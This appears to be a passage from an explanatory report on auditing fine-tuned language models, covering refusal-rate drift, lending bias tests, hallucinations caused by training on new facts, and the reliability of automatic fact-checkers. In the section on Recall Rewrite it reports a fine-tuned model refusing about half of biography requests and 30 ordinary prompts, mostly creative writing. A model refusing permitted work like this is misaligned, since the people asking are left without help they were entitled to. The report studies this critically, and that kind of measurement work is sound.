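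That nine-point spread is more than twice the four-point fall in general refusals in the lending case, where Seth and colleagues trained the model only once. They switched off random word choice, so their figures should vary somewhat less than the most extreme pair in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. But the confidence intervals in the lending table account only for the choice of prompts, and would be wider if they also accounted for variation between training runs.

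Fraser and colleagues found that Llama was much less harmful after training on its own answers to the training questions than after training on answers written by people. They conclude that most of the damage comes from new material in the training data rather than from the fine-tuning process. A bank's loan decisions would be new material to most models.

Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of learning rate (how far each step changes the weights), batch size and number of steps often cause the loss of safety during fine-tuning, and that better choices reduce it. The assistant therefore needs a new test even after routine retraining on newer loans.

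### A scoring error caused by apostrophes

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that included finance. Its 216 runs combined three small models, three fields (healthcare, law and finance), two versions of the training data, four training methods and three random seeds. Each adapted model received 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. A program counted an answer as a refusal if its first 600 characters contained one of 24 phrases, such as "I cannot".

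After legal training, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse rose from 8.5 to 10.2 per cent. The first version of the study had reported a rise from 13.0 to 70.2 per cent because the scoring program recognised only straight apostrophes, and the model often wrote words such as "can't" with curly ones. Paramkusham got the lower figures by correcting the program and scoring the same answers again.

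Anyone who read ten of the answers that the program had counted as failures to refuse would almost certainly have noticed the error, because about six in seven of them were refusals. Repeating the training hadn't exposed it, because the false jump appeared with all three seeds. More prompts wouldn't have helped, because the program would have misclassified those answers too.

The corrected results show a modest effect. For the two models that refused most harmful requests before fine-tuning, the failure rate after ordinary fine-tuning rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. With unaltered financial data, it rose by 2.8 points for Gemma 2 2B and 2.7 for Llama, close to the four-point change in the lending assistant. Paramkusham's training data consisted of general financial questions and short texts labelled by sentiment, and none of the tests concerned lending.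 A small change on HarmBench may be common after financial training, but these runs can't show whether it was accompanied by a larger fault in lending.

The third model, TinyLlama, had refused none of the 200 requests before fine-tuning, so its score could not get worse. Someone who looked only at drift would have called it the most stable of the three.

Paramkusham also ran a bias test but used only its first 100 questions, so the margin of error was about 10 points. Gemma's and Llama's scores each moved by no more than 3 points. These results don't establish a change in bias, but they also don't rule out one large enough to matter to a lender.

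A score can also mislead when an answer is neither a refusal nor useful help. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that training a model to give constrained answers, such as yes or no, can damage its ability to write coherent text, which leads to inconsistent safety results. Training data for loan approvals could easily take this form. In a medical example from Seth and colleagues, their fine-tuned model was asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a cabinet without leaving a record, and it repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements. A program that looks for refusal phrases might count this as compliance, although the answer wouldn't help anyone steal the drugs.

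*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends reporting perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, alongside every safety score. This may catch garbled answers but is less likely to catch a fluent sentence repeated many times, because repeated text is easy for a language model to predict.

### What a lending test set needs

The test prompts should come from the work the assistant will do. In *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, Bowen, Price and colleagues took real American mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked leading commercial models to recommend a decision and an interest rate. On average, the models recommended rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering the credit score by 30 points. A lender can act on a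 result in those units, but not on a refusal rate. Bowen and colleagues didn't test models fine-tuned on a bank's own loans, but a bank could test its own assistant the same way.

Adversarial prompts are still worth including, because a loan officer might ask the assistant to justify a decision already made for a bad reason. The set also needs legitimate questions that sound similar, such as whether a lender may ask about an applicant's marital status, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score. Seth and colleagues guard against this in their general tests by separately counting refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, but they report no such figure for the lending assistant.

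Twenty-four prompts are too few for most purposes. If an assistant cited a protected trait in none of 24 answers, its true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. An auditor would need about 300 answers without such a citation to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 per cent. Measuring a rate near 67 per cent to within 5 points would take about 340 answers. The prompts need to cover different cases, since testing 300 rewordings of ten applications would reveal little about how the assistant handles other applications. If the bank can afford it, training the model with several random seeds would show how much of a change is due to chance.

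People who know lending rules should then read a random sample of the answers without being told which model wrote them. They need separate labels for an answer that relies on a protected trait, one that mentions the trait only to reject it, a refusal and an incoherent reply. Two readers should label the same sample independently, so the bank can measure how often they agree before using their labels to check a program that flags discriminatory answers. The sample should include answers the program passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise a program that misses discriminatory answers could look accurate.

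## How training on new facts can cause hallucination

Organisations often fine-tune a model on facts it has never seen, such as a hospital's protocols or the terms of a bank's products. Learning these facts often makes the model more accurate about them, but experiments since 2024 have found that it can also make the model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

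Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this question in a controlled experiment, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S, which had not yet been instruction-tuned, on closed-book questions such as where a person was born or who founded a company. The questions were generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more answers chosen partly at random, for a total of 170 answers per question.

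| Category | Most probable answer | Random answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten sets | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right with some sets | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions and varied the share of unknown facts from none to all. They trained the model for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set) and tested it on questions about other people, places and things. The training data didn't contain the test answers, so a lower score meant the model had become worse at using facts it had learned earlier.

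The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had hardly reduced accuracy, and removing them from the training set made little difference, but they did reduce it later as the model learned them.

| Training facts | All test questions, at peak (%) | All test questions, after 50 epochs (%) | Highly known questions, at peak (%) | Highly known questions, after 50 epochs (%) |
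|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K is the number of known training facts the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts equal to a tenth of the training set therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, slightly more than learning the same number of known facts raised it. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, but by at most 6 points, compared with 14 on the kinds in the training set.

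Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but the model has learned few of the new facts by then, so this is little use to an organisation that wants to teach it those facts. Another option is to replace the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent, and further training no longer lowered it. The model answered only 58.7 per cent of questions, so correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent of all questions. But wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent, which could make this a good trade-off in a hospital.

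The experiment tested one model, using full fine-tuning and short answers. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned to give answers that were not based on its existing knowledge. Later experiments point to other causes.

### Entirely unfamiliar kinds of fact

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people to control exactly what a model knew. Each person had a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through short biographies, then used half of them for fine-tuning and half for testing. The other 1,000 remained unknown to the model. The fine-tuning questions either asked for one of the four facts directly or required some reasoning, such as working out whether two people's subjects belonged to the same field.

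For the direct questions, they first fine-tuned the model on known people only. They then replaced the known people with unknown ones for one kind of fact at a time and left the other three unchanged.

| Kind of fact replaced | Accuracy on that kind before (%) | Accuracy on that kind after (%) | Real-world questions after (%; 19.9 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 65.0 | 32.2 | 16.8 |
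| Subject | 51.9 | 24.4 | 16.5 |
| University | 44.2 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the other three kinds of invented fact never fell by more than about 3 points, probably because training still included facts of the same kinds about known people.

Dang and colleagues also varied how many of the facts of one kind were new. When they kept the remaining known examples of that kind, accuracy declined slowly until most of the facts were new. When they removed the known examples, even a few new facts did severe damage. A training set of mostly known facts can therefore still be harmful if everything it contains about, say, referral routes is new to the model. Removing the known examples also gave the model less practice with that kind of question, which could explain part of the result. This explanation is less convincing for the real-world questions, where accuracy also fell faster.

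Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. As the share of new facts rose, the model gave less weight to the person's name when it began its answer and more to the rest of the question. Because the rest of the question is the same for everyone, the model could answer with another person's university. The researchers tested this explanation by penalising changes in attention during training, which reduced the errors. But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole cause.

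The errors also spread through similar wording. After the model learned new facts through one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd. It fell by only 6.7 per cent on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

One remedy was to finish training with facts the model had learned before fine-tuning. When these made up 20 per cent of the training data, the model did almost as well on the invented people as one trained only on such facts. Mixing the same examples throughout the training data worked less well.

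### Damage to existing knowledge

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, treat these errors as forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts that they had kept out of training. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93 per cent in the first two epochs, while the model was learning how to answer, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained only on known facts, there was no such fall.

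If an organisation doesn't need the model to learn new facts, it can freeze some of the weights. Each layer of a model has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately and stores much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues froze everything except the attention parts. The model still learned to answer in the right format and kept nearly all of the old facts, but it learned almost none of the new ones.

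If the organisation does want the new facts, it can use self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model limits how far the model may change:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the task.
2. Save a copy, called the teacher, and leave it unchanged.
3. Continue training the original on known and new facts together. At each word, compare the probabilities that the model and the teacher assign to every possible next word.
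4. Adjust the model's weights to reduce a total penalty, which is the error on the training answers plus the difference from the teacher's probabilities.

The difference from the teacher is zero when the model and the teacher assign identical probabilities. The model can still change its answer to a new question, but the penalty on this difference discourages changes that the training answers don't require.

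| Training method | New facts learned (%) | Test facts still answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Feed-forward parts only | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Attention parts only | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning | About 91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | – | 95.8 |

LoRA gave little protection. At every rank Kaplan and colleagues tried, the model ended with at most 84 per cent of the test facts right.

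The losses were smaller with more realistic data. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0 per cent in the base model to 79.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions. It rose to 85.2 per cent with self-distillation and 86.0 per cent with attention-only training. Kaplan and colleagues also report a 7.4-point loss for ordinary fine-tuning, but they measure it from a peak reached during training. An auditor comparing the base model with the finished one would see a fall of 2.5 points.

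To find the cause, they taught the model facts about invented places. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise worded the same, and the model learned both sets completely. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the realistic names but by no more than 4 with the codes. If the model had simply learned to guess, the codes should have done as much harm. The result also limits how much of the drop similar wording can explain.

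Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified model of memory, in which every name has an internal representation, much like an embedding, and learning one fact disturbs others in proportion to the overlap between their names:

change to an old answer's score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the new and old names

These disturbances add up over many facts. In a simplified model, forgetting depends on the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old name, so doubling the overlap does as much harm as learning four times as many facts. Kaplan and colleagues use this simplified model only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. With 10,000 new facts at four levels of overlap, the losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the predicted order.

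### How well the remedies work

The evidence that mixing known facts into the training data helps prevent hallucination is uneven. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3.1 8B between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts, either alone or with one or ten known facts for each unknown one. They tested each version on all 21,036 questions in their dataset.

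When trained on 3,000 new facts and no known ones, the model became less reliable on 23.5 per cent of questions. Adding ten known facts for each new one reduced this to 14.9 per cent, but the model then learned only 48 per cent of the new facts instead of 98 per cent. Part of the reduction may therefore have come from learning fewer new facts. Adding one known fact for each new one was a better compromise, with 20.2 per cent of questions affected and 92 per cent of the new facts learned. With 500 new facts, however, the ten-to-one mixture slightly worsened the loss of reliability.

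Even a very small training set could be harmful. After training on ten new facts, the model never gave the right answer to 409 of the 2,732 questions it had always answered correctly before. On 111 other questions, it went from never right to always right. Training also nearly eliminated a useful behavior, declining to answer. The original model declined 3,189 questions, while versions trained on ten or more new facts declined at most five.

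Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, keep the unfamiliar examples but reduce their influence. They asked the base model each of 10,178 medical exam questions 100 times, with the answer options in different orders, and sorted the questions into four equal groups by how often it was right. During training, they gave the group with the most errors a weight of 0.1, the next group 0.5, and the other two full weight.

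For Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on six medical tests was 54.2 per cent before fine-tuning, 54.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.0 after fine-tuning with the new weights. The gain is modest, but the weights guard against a large loss of accuracy. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model only on the group with the most errors, its average fell to 27.2 per cent, compared with 54.4 after training on an equal number of randomly chosen questions. Some questions that a model nearly always gets wrong may have incorrect answer keys, which would make training on that group harmful for a different reason.

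They also report an improvement on HaluEval, a benchmark that tested whether the models could spot hallucinations in somebody else's text. A model could get better at that and still make up facts in its own answers.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 conversations written by volunteers and compared several ways of removing claims that the model could not have known. Two were new:

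- In Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes its own answer to each question that needs factual knowledge. A second model splits the answer into separate claims, checks them against Wikipedia and writes a new training answer from those that Wikipedia supports.
- In Recall Rewrite, a second model splits the volunteer's answer into claims and writes five questions about each. The base model answers each question twice. A claim stays if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the answer without the other claims.

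If too little information remains, either method can turn the training answer into a refusal. Becker and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models for short biographies of 500 people and had other models check each claim.

| Training data | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 |
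| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 |

By these figures, Recall Rewrite cut unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000 but also removed about half of the supported ones. The model refused to write about half of the people. Becker and colleagues also report a score that counts each refusal as fully correct. It rose from 34.1 to 76.4, which makes the improvement look much larger. Some refusals served neither safety nor accuracy. On a general instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

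A further experiment changed only the share of known claims in the training data, keeping the number of answers and refusals constant. About 39 per cent of the claims in the biographies had support when none or half of the training claims were known, compared with 51.8 per cent when all were known. If that pattern holds elsewhere, removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may achieve little. None of these tests used medical, legal or financial training data.

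### A paired test of the base and adapted models

These experiments suggest a test that a hospital could run on its own model. The hospital would turn a sample of the facts in its training data into questions, then ask the base model each question several times, with different worked examples in the prompt. The answers would show which facts are new to the model and, more usefully, whether an entire category of facts is new.

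The hospital would then write test questions on facts that the base model mostly knows and that are not in the fine-tuning data. Some questions should resemble the new material in wording or names. If the fine-tuning data introduce new drugs, for example, the test should include established drugs with similar names. Other questions should cover unrelated subjects, because Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage could spread to them. After fine-tuning, the hospital would ask the base and fine-tuned models the same questions, with the same prompts and settings.

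Suppose that there are 1,000 questions and the results are as follows:

| | Adapted model right | Adapted model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Base model wrong** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Total** | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has fallen from 80 to 74 per cent, a net loss of 60 correct answers. The adapted model now gets wrong 80 of the questions that the base model got right, or one in ten, and has gained 20 new correct answers.

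McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain the imbalance between losses and gains. It ignores the 900 questions on which the models agree, because they don't show which model is better. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and about 50 of the 100 changed answers would fall on each side. The test statistic is:

(losses − gains)² ÷ (losses + gains) = (80 − 20)² ÷ (80 + 20) = 36

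A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. A value of 36 would occur about twice in a billion, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Now suppose the model had lost 80 answers and gained 80. Accuracy would still be 80 per cent and McNemar's statistic would be zero, although the model would have lost just as many correct answers. The hospital therefore needs to report the losses as well as the test result. In the example, the model lost 10 per cent of the 800 answers it had known, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 12 per cent. The rise in MedGemma's exam score after medical training is also a net figure, so it does not show how many correct answers the model lost.

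As in the refusal tests, some answers may change between runs even without fine-tuning. If an auditor selects questions that the base model answered correctly once, some of those answers will be lucky guesses, which would later look like losses. Running the base model again on the final questions shows how many answers change without fine-tuning. To test whether the new facts caused the losses, the hospital could also train a version on known facts only, as Kaplan and colleagues did, and compare it with the same base model.

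A count of right and wrong answers also misses the loss of caution that Pletenev and colleagues found. If the base model declines to answer and the adapted model gives a false answer, both responses count as wrong, although only the false answer could mislead a doctor. The auditor should record refusals separately and include some questions that the base model can't answer.

The result applies only to the facts tested. A few dozen questions about children's doses would be too few to rule out losses in that subject, just as 24 prompts were too few for the lending assistant. The losses may also be concentrated in a subject that nobody thought to test.

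Long answers, such as discharge letters or scientific explanations, need a different method. Two models rarely make the same claims in the same order, so their answers can't be compared claim by claim. An auditor can instead give both models the same prompts, check every claim and compare the number of false claims per answer. The auditor also has to report the number of correct claims and refusals, since a model can reduce its errors by writing less.

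## Scientific models compared with the general models they were built from

In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called SciFactCheck and checked long answers from 18 models claim by claim. Seven of the models were fine-tuned on scientific text, and they compared each of these with its general-purpose base model.

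The benchmark covers 500 concepts in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Examples include silver nanoparticles, the gig economy and the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Each model received 2,500 prompts, one per concept, to write a 200-word paragraph of factual claims without references. After each paragraph, it received a second prompt to provide supporting references. Abu Ahmad and colleagues describe the setting as closed-book.

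### How a paragraph becomes a score

Suppose a model writes that silver nanoparticles are under 100 nanometres wide, kill bacteria and heal any wound in a day. The first two claims could be right and the third wrong, so one verdict on the whole sentence would be misleading. Automatic fact-checkers therefore work in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short claims that make sense by themselves.
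2. A search program looks for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

SciFactCheck uses two checkers that draw on different evidence. OpenFActScore searches the survey paper or encyclopedia article the concept came from, and a small model, Gemma 7B, judges each claim against the five most relevant paragraphs. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) searches Google and is designed to skip anything that evidence can't settle, such as advice, opinions and a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape.

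VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40 per cent of a model's claims are wrong. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 176 and contradicted 9. The other 135 were inconclusive, often because the results didn't mention part of the claim.

### Three kinds of error

SciFactCheck looks for three kinds of hallucination:

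- An unverifiable claim is one that a trusted source doesn't confirm, such as an invented statistic about how often meditation has a certain effect.
- An overclaim exaggerates how widely or how certainly something holds. An example is the claim that cognitive behavioural therapy removes all symptoms of depression.
- A false citation attributes a claim to a publication that doesn't exist.

The two checkers measure the first kind. No established test exists for overclaiming, so Abu Ahmad and colleagues used two indirect measures. One rates how certain the wording sounds, from 1 to 6. The other is the average log probability the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) in its own answer. This value is always negative, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model gave its own words.

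Neither measure tests whether a statement goes beyond the evidence. A statement can sound certain and be right, as in "Water boils at 100°C at sea level." A model can also give its words a low probability only because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence. Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully established that these measures capture overclaiming.

### The citation score

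False references matter because readers often pass them on. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection of papers.

To score a list of references, SciFactCheck counts the valid ones, meaning those whose titles closely match a real publication. It combines two figures:

precision = valid citations ÷ all citations given

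recall = valid citations ÷ target number of citations, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If no citation is valid, the score is zero. With a target of five, two quite different models can get the same score:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations given | 5 | 10 |
| Valid citations | 2 | 3 |
| Precision | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score | 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 0.4 |
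| False citations | 3 | 7 |

Model B gives the reader one more real reference and four more false ones than model A, a difference that can't be seen from the score. A researcher who will look up every reference might accept that tradeoff, but someone who will paste the list into a report should prefer model A.

An answer with no references also scores the same as one with only false references. SciTulu 7B, one of the scientific models, often just repeated the two sample references in the prompt, which the researchers didn't count. It gave an average of 0.2 other references per answer and scored 0.013. That is a poor result, but it isn't evidence that the model invented many sources.

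VeriScore uses the same formula for claims, with the median number of claims in the field as its target, so it penalises short answers. SciLitLLM 7B wrote an average of 14.4 claims per paragraph, compared with 17.1 for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. If 60 per cent of both models' claims were supported and the target were 17, they would score 0.55 and 0.60. The published scores are 0.549 and 0.594, so the shorter answers could account for most of the gap. OpenFActScore also gave the scientific model a lower score, so length probably doesn't explain all of it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticises the median as a poor estimate of how many claims a complete answer needs, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. An auditor would do better to report citations this way too.

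### Results for the two groups

The first comparison pools answers from nine general models and seven scientific models. The table gives the median scores and the effect size (the gap between the group averages relative to the spread of scores).

| Measure | General models | Scientific models | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the survey or encyclopedia (OpenFActScore) | 0.667 | 0.632 | 0.15 |
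| Support on the web (VeriScore) | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.13 |
| Citation score | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |
| Certainty of wording (1 to 6) | 4.837 | 4.869 | 0.15 |
| Average log probability | −0.125 | −0.154 | 0.36 |

The scientific models did worse than the general models on support and citations. They also sounded more certain, although they assigned lower probabilities to their own words. All five differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of answers in each group, even a trivial difference would be significant.

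By the usual convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.15 would mean that a randomly chosen answer from a general model beats one from a scientific model about 54 times in 100. The wording scores differ by 0.03 points on a six-point scale, too little for any reader to notice.

The citation result is more serious in absolute terms. One valid reference in a list of six gives a score of 0.182, so the typical general model already did badly. The median of zero means at least half of the scientific models' answers earned no credit for references.

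### Results for the seven pairs

Pooling the models can mislead because the general group includes two Llama 2 chat models that aren't the base of any scientific model in the comparison. Comparing each scientific model with its own base gives better evidence of drift. Each cell below gives the base model's average score, then the scientific model's.

| Scientific model (base model) | Survey support | Web support | Citation score | Certainty of wording | Log probability |
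|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2 7B) | 0.627, 0.632 | – | 0.059, 0.013 | 4.765, 4.821 | −0.166, −0.228 |
| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2 70B) | 0.656, 0.655 | 0.662, 0.653 | 0.300, 0.177 | 4.793, 4.802 | −0.205, −0.169 |
| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.650, 0.628 | 0.604, 0.629 | 0.400, 0.327 | 4.787, 4.793 | −0.360, −0.374 |
| SciLitLLM 7B (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.652, 0.598 | 0.594, 0.549 | 0.250, 0.212 | 4.782, 4.747 | −0.116, −0.173 |
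| SciLitLLM 14B (Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.667, 0.604 | – | 0.323, 0.278 | 4.807, 4.791 | −0.114, −0.105 |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen3-8B) | 0.671, 0.605 | – | 0.274, 0.164 | 4.850, 4.912 | −0.097, −0.141 |
| S1-Base 32B (Qwen3-32B) | 0.660, 0.608 | – | 0.373, 0.231 | 4.833, 4.853 | −0.149, −0.108 |

Citations got worse in all seven pairs. Survey support fell in five and barely changed in the two SciTulu pairs. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran VeriScore on only eight models because it takes a lot of computation, leaving three pairs to compare. In those, one scientific model did clearly worse than its general model, one did almost the same and one did better.

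Only OpenScholar did better than its base model, scoring 0.629 for web support against 0.604 for Llama 3.1, although it scored lower on survey support. The two checkers used different evidence, so both results could be right. OpenScholar might make more true claims that do not appear in a particular survey paper. Its developers built it to work with retrieval from 45 million papers, so a closed-book test is also weak evidence of how the full system performs.

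The finding about confidence holds up least well. The scientific model gave its words a lower probability in all four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a higher one in all three larger pairs. Both SciLitLLM models sounded less certain than their base models. Only SciTulu 7B and S1-Base 8B clearly combined more certain wording with lower probabilities. (OpenScholar did too, but its change in wording was too small to distinguish from chance.)

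According to the paper's abstract, scientific models "exhibit degraded factual reliability across all hallucination types and scientific domains". That wording fits the pooled averages but not the comparisons between each scientific model and the general model it was built from. The discussion section's claim that scientific fine-tuning did not generally improve factual accuracy is more defensible. These results do not support a university choosing a model because it is described as "scientific".

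The experiment can't establish why the scores fell, because the developers used different training data and methods. Training on new facts may have made the models less accurate about facts they had already learned, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, but errors in the scientific texts could also have contributed. Finding the cause would require training several versions of one model under controlled conditions.

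### How far to trust the checkers

Abu Ahmad and colleagues had people judge 958 claims made by two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar. Two people with at least a bachelor's degree in the field judged each claim. They first decided whether it was worth checking as a scientific claim, then whether the survey paper and VeriScore's search results supported it.

The two reviewers disagreed about which claims needed checking in 23 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa was only 0.29, where 0 means chance agreement. One disputed claim was that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings for medical implants, with no comparison given. In engineering, both reviewers considered a claim worth checking in 102 of 200 cases. A checker has to decide which claims to check before it can calculate a score, and changing the rule for choosing them would change the score even if the model's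 text stayed the same.

When both reviewers thought a claim worth checking, they agreed on whether it was supported with a kappa of 0.30, ranging from 0.57 in the life sciences to 0.06 in arts and humanities. The checkers agreed with the reviewers no better than that. VeriScore's kappa was 0.27, and OpenFActScore's was 0.05, hardly more than chance. VeriScore had an advantage because the reviewers were reading its search results. In arts and humanities, VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than any other website.

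OpenFActScore's low agreement is a particular problem because no other support measure covers all seven pairs. Its lower scores for five scientific models show that their text changed in a way that affects the checker. The models may have made more false claims or written about points the survey didn't cover.

The citation checker is more reliable, since a publication either exists or doesn't. In a manual check of 115 references, it was right about 90 per cent of the time. But 8 of the 39 references it accepted were false, and the researchers had chosen its matching threshold using the same 115 references. It also doesn't check whether a real publication supports the paragraph, and ten of the real references were about the wrong topic.

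Other experiments have found similar problems with fact-checkers. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found that the best system on one set of scientific claims scored 0.70 there but about 0.31 on social media claims about climate change. Giving the systems the correct evidence, instead of the evidence they had found, raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right evidence.

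Human experts aren't an easy solution either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers in the set, and 120 of these contained a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of the hidden claims correctly, whereas rejecting every claim would have scored 84 per cent. Accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent after the specialists reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable checking programs.

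On the same benchmark, VeriScore was right 52.5 per cent of the time and recognised only 37 per cent of the supported claims. A newer checker that reads whole documents reached 83.4 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 per cent with GPT-5. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because Huang and colleagues had used its verdicts to revise the benchmark's answers. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim. At about 20 claims per paragraph, running it on all 2,500 SciFactCheck paragraphs would cost roughly $58,000 per model.

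### What an auditor can conclude from an unreliable checker

An auditor can correct a score if the checker's error rates are known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of the same answers to estimate two rates. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Then:

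true share supported = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a checker with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 60 per cent of a base model's claims and 55 per cent of the adapted model's. Corrected for the checker's errors, the shares are 60 and 50 per cent, so the drift is 10 percentage points rather than 5.

Now suppose the checker accepts slightly fewer of the adapted model's supported claims, only 0.7 of them, because their wording is more technical. The corrected share for the adapted model becomes 0.25 ÷ 0.4, or 62.5 per cent. The same measured scores now mean that fine-tuning slightly improved the model.

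Errors of this kind are plausible. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found that the five checkers it tested tended to reject correct claims that heavily paraphrased the source and to accept false ones that copied its words. Fine-tuning on scientific papers changes how a model writes, so the checkers' error rates may well change too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming the same error rates for two models without justification, especially when their scores are close. SciFactCheck's human check of claims can't settle this, because neither GPT-4o-mini nor Sonar belongs to any of the seven pairs.

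In Godbole and Jia's tests, two leading checkers were wrong in 20 and 26 per cent of cases about whether two systems differed significantly. But when human labels showed that one system was significantly better, no checker scored the other significantly higher. An auditor could therefore treat a large fall in support as a good reason to investigate, and a change of 0.02, like OpenScholar's, as unresolved.

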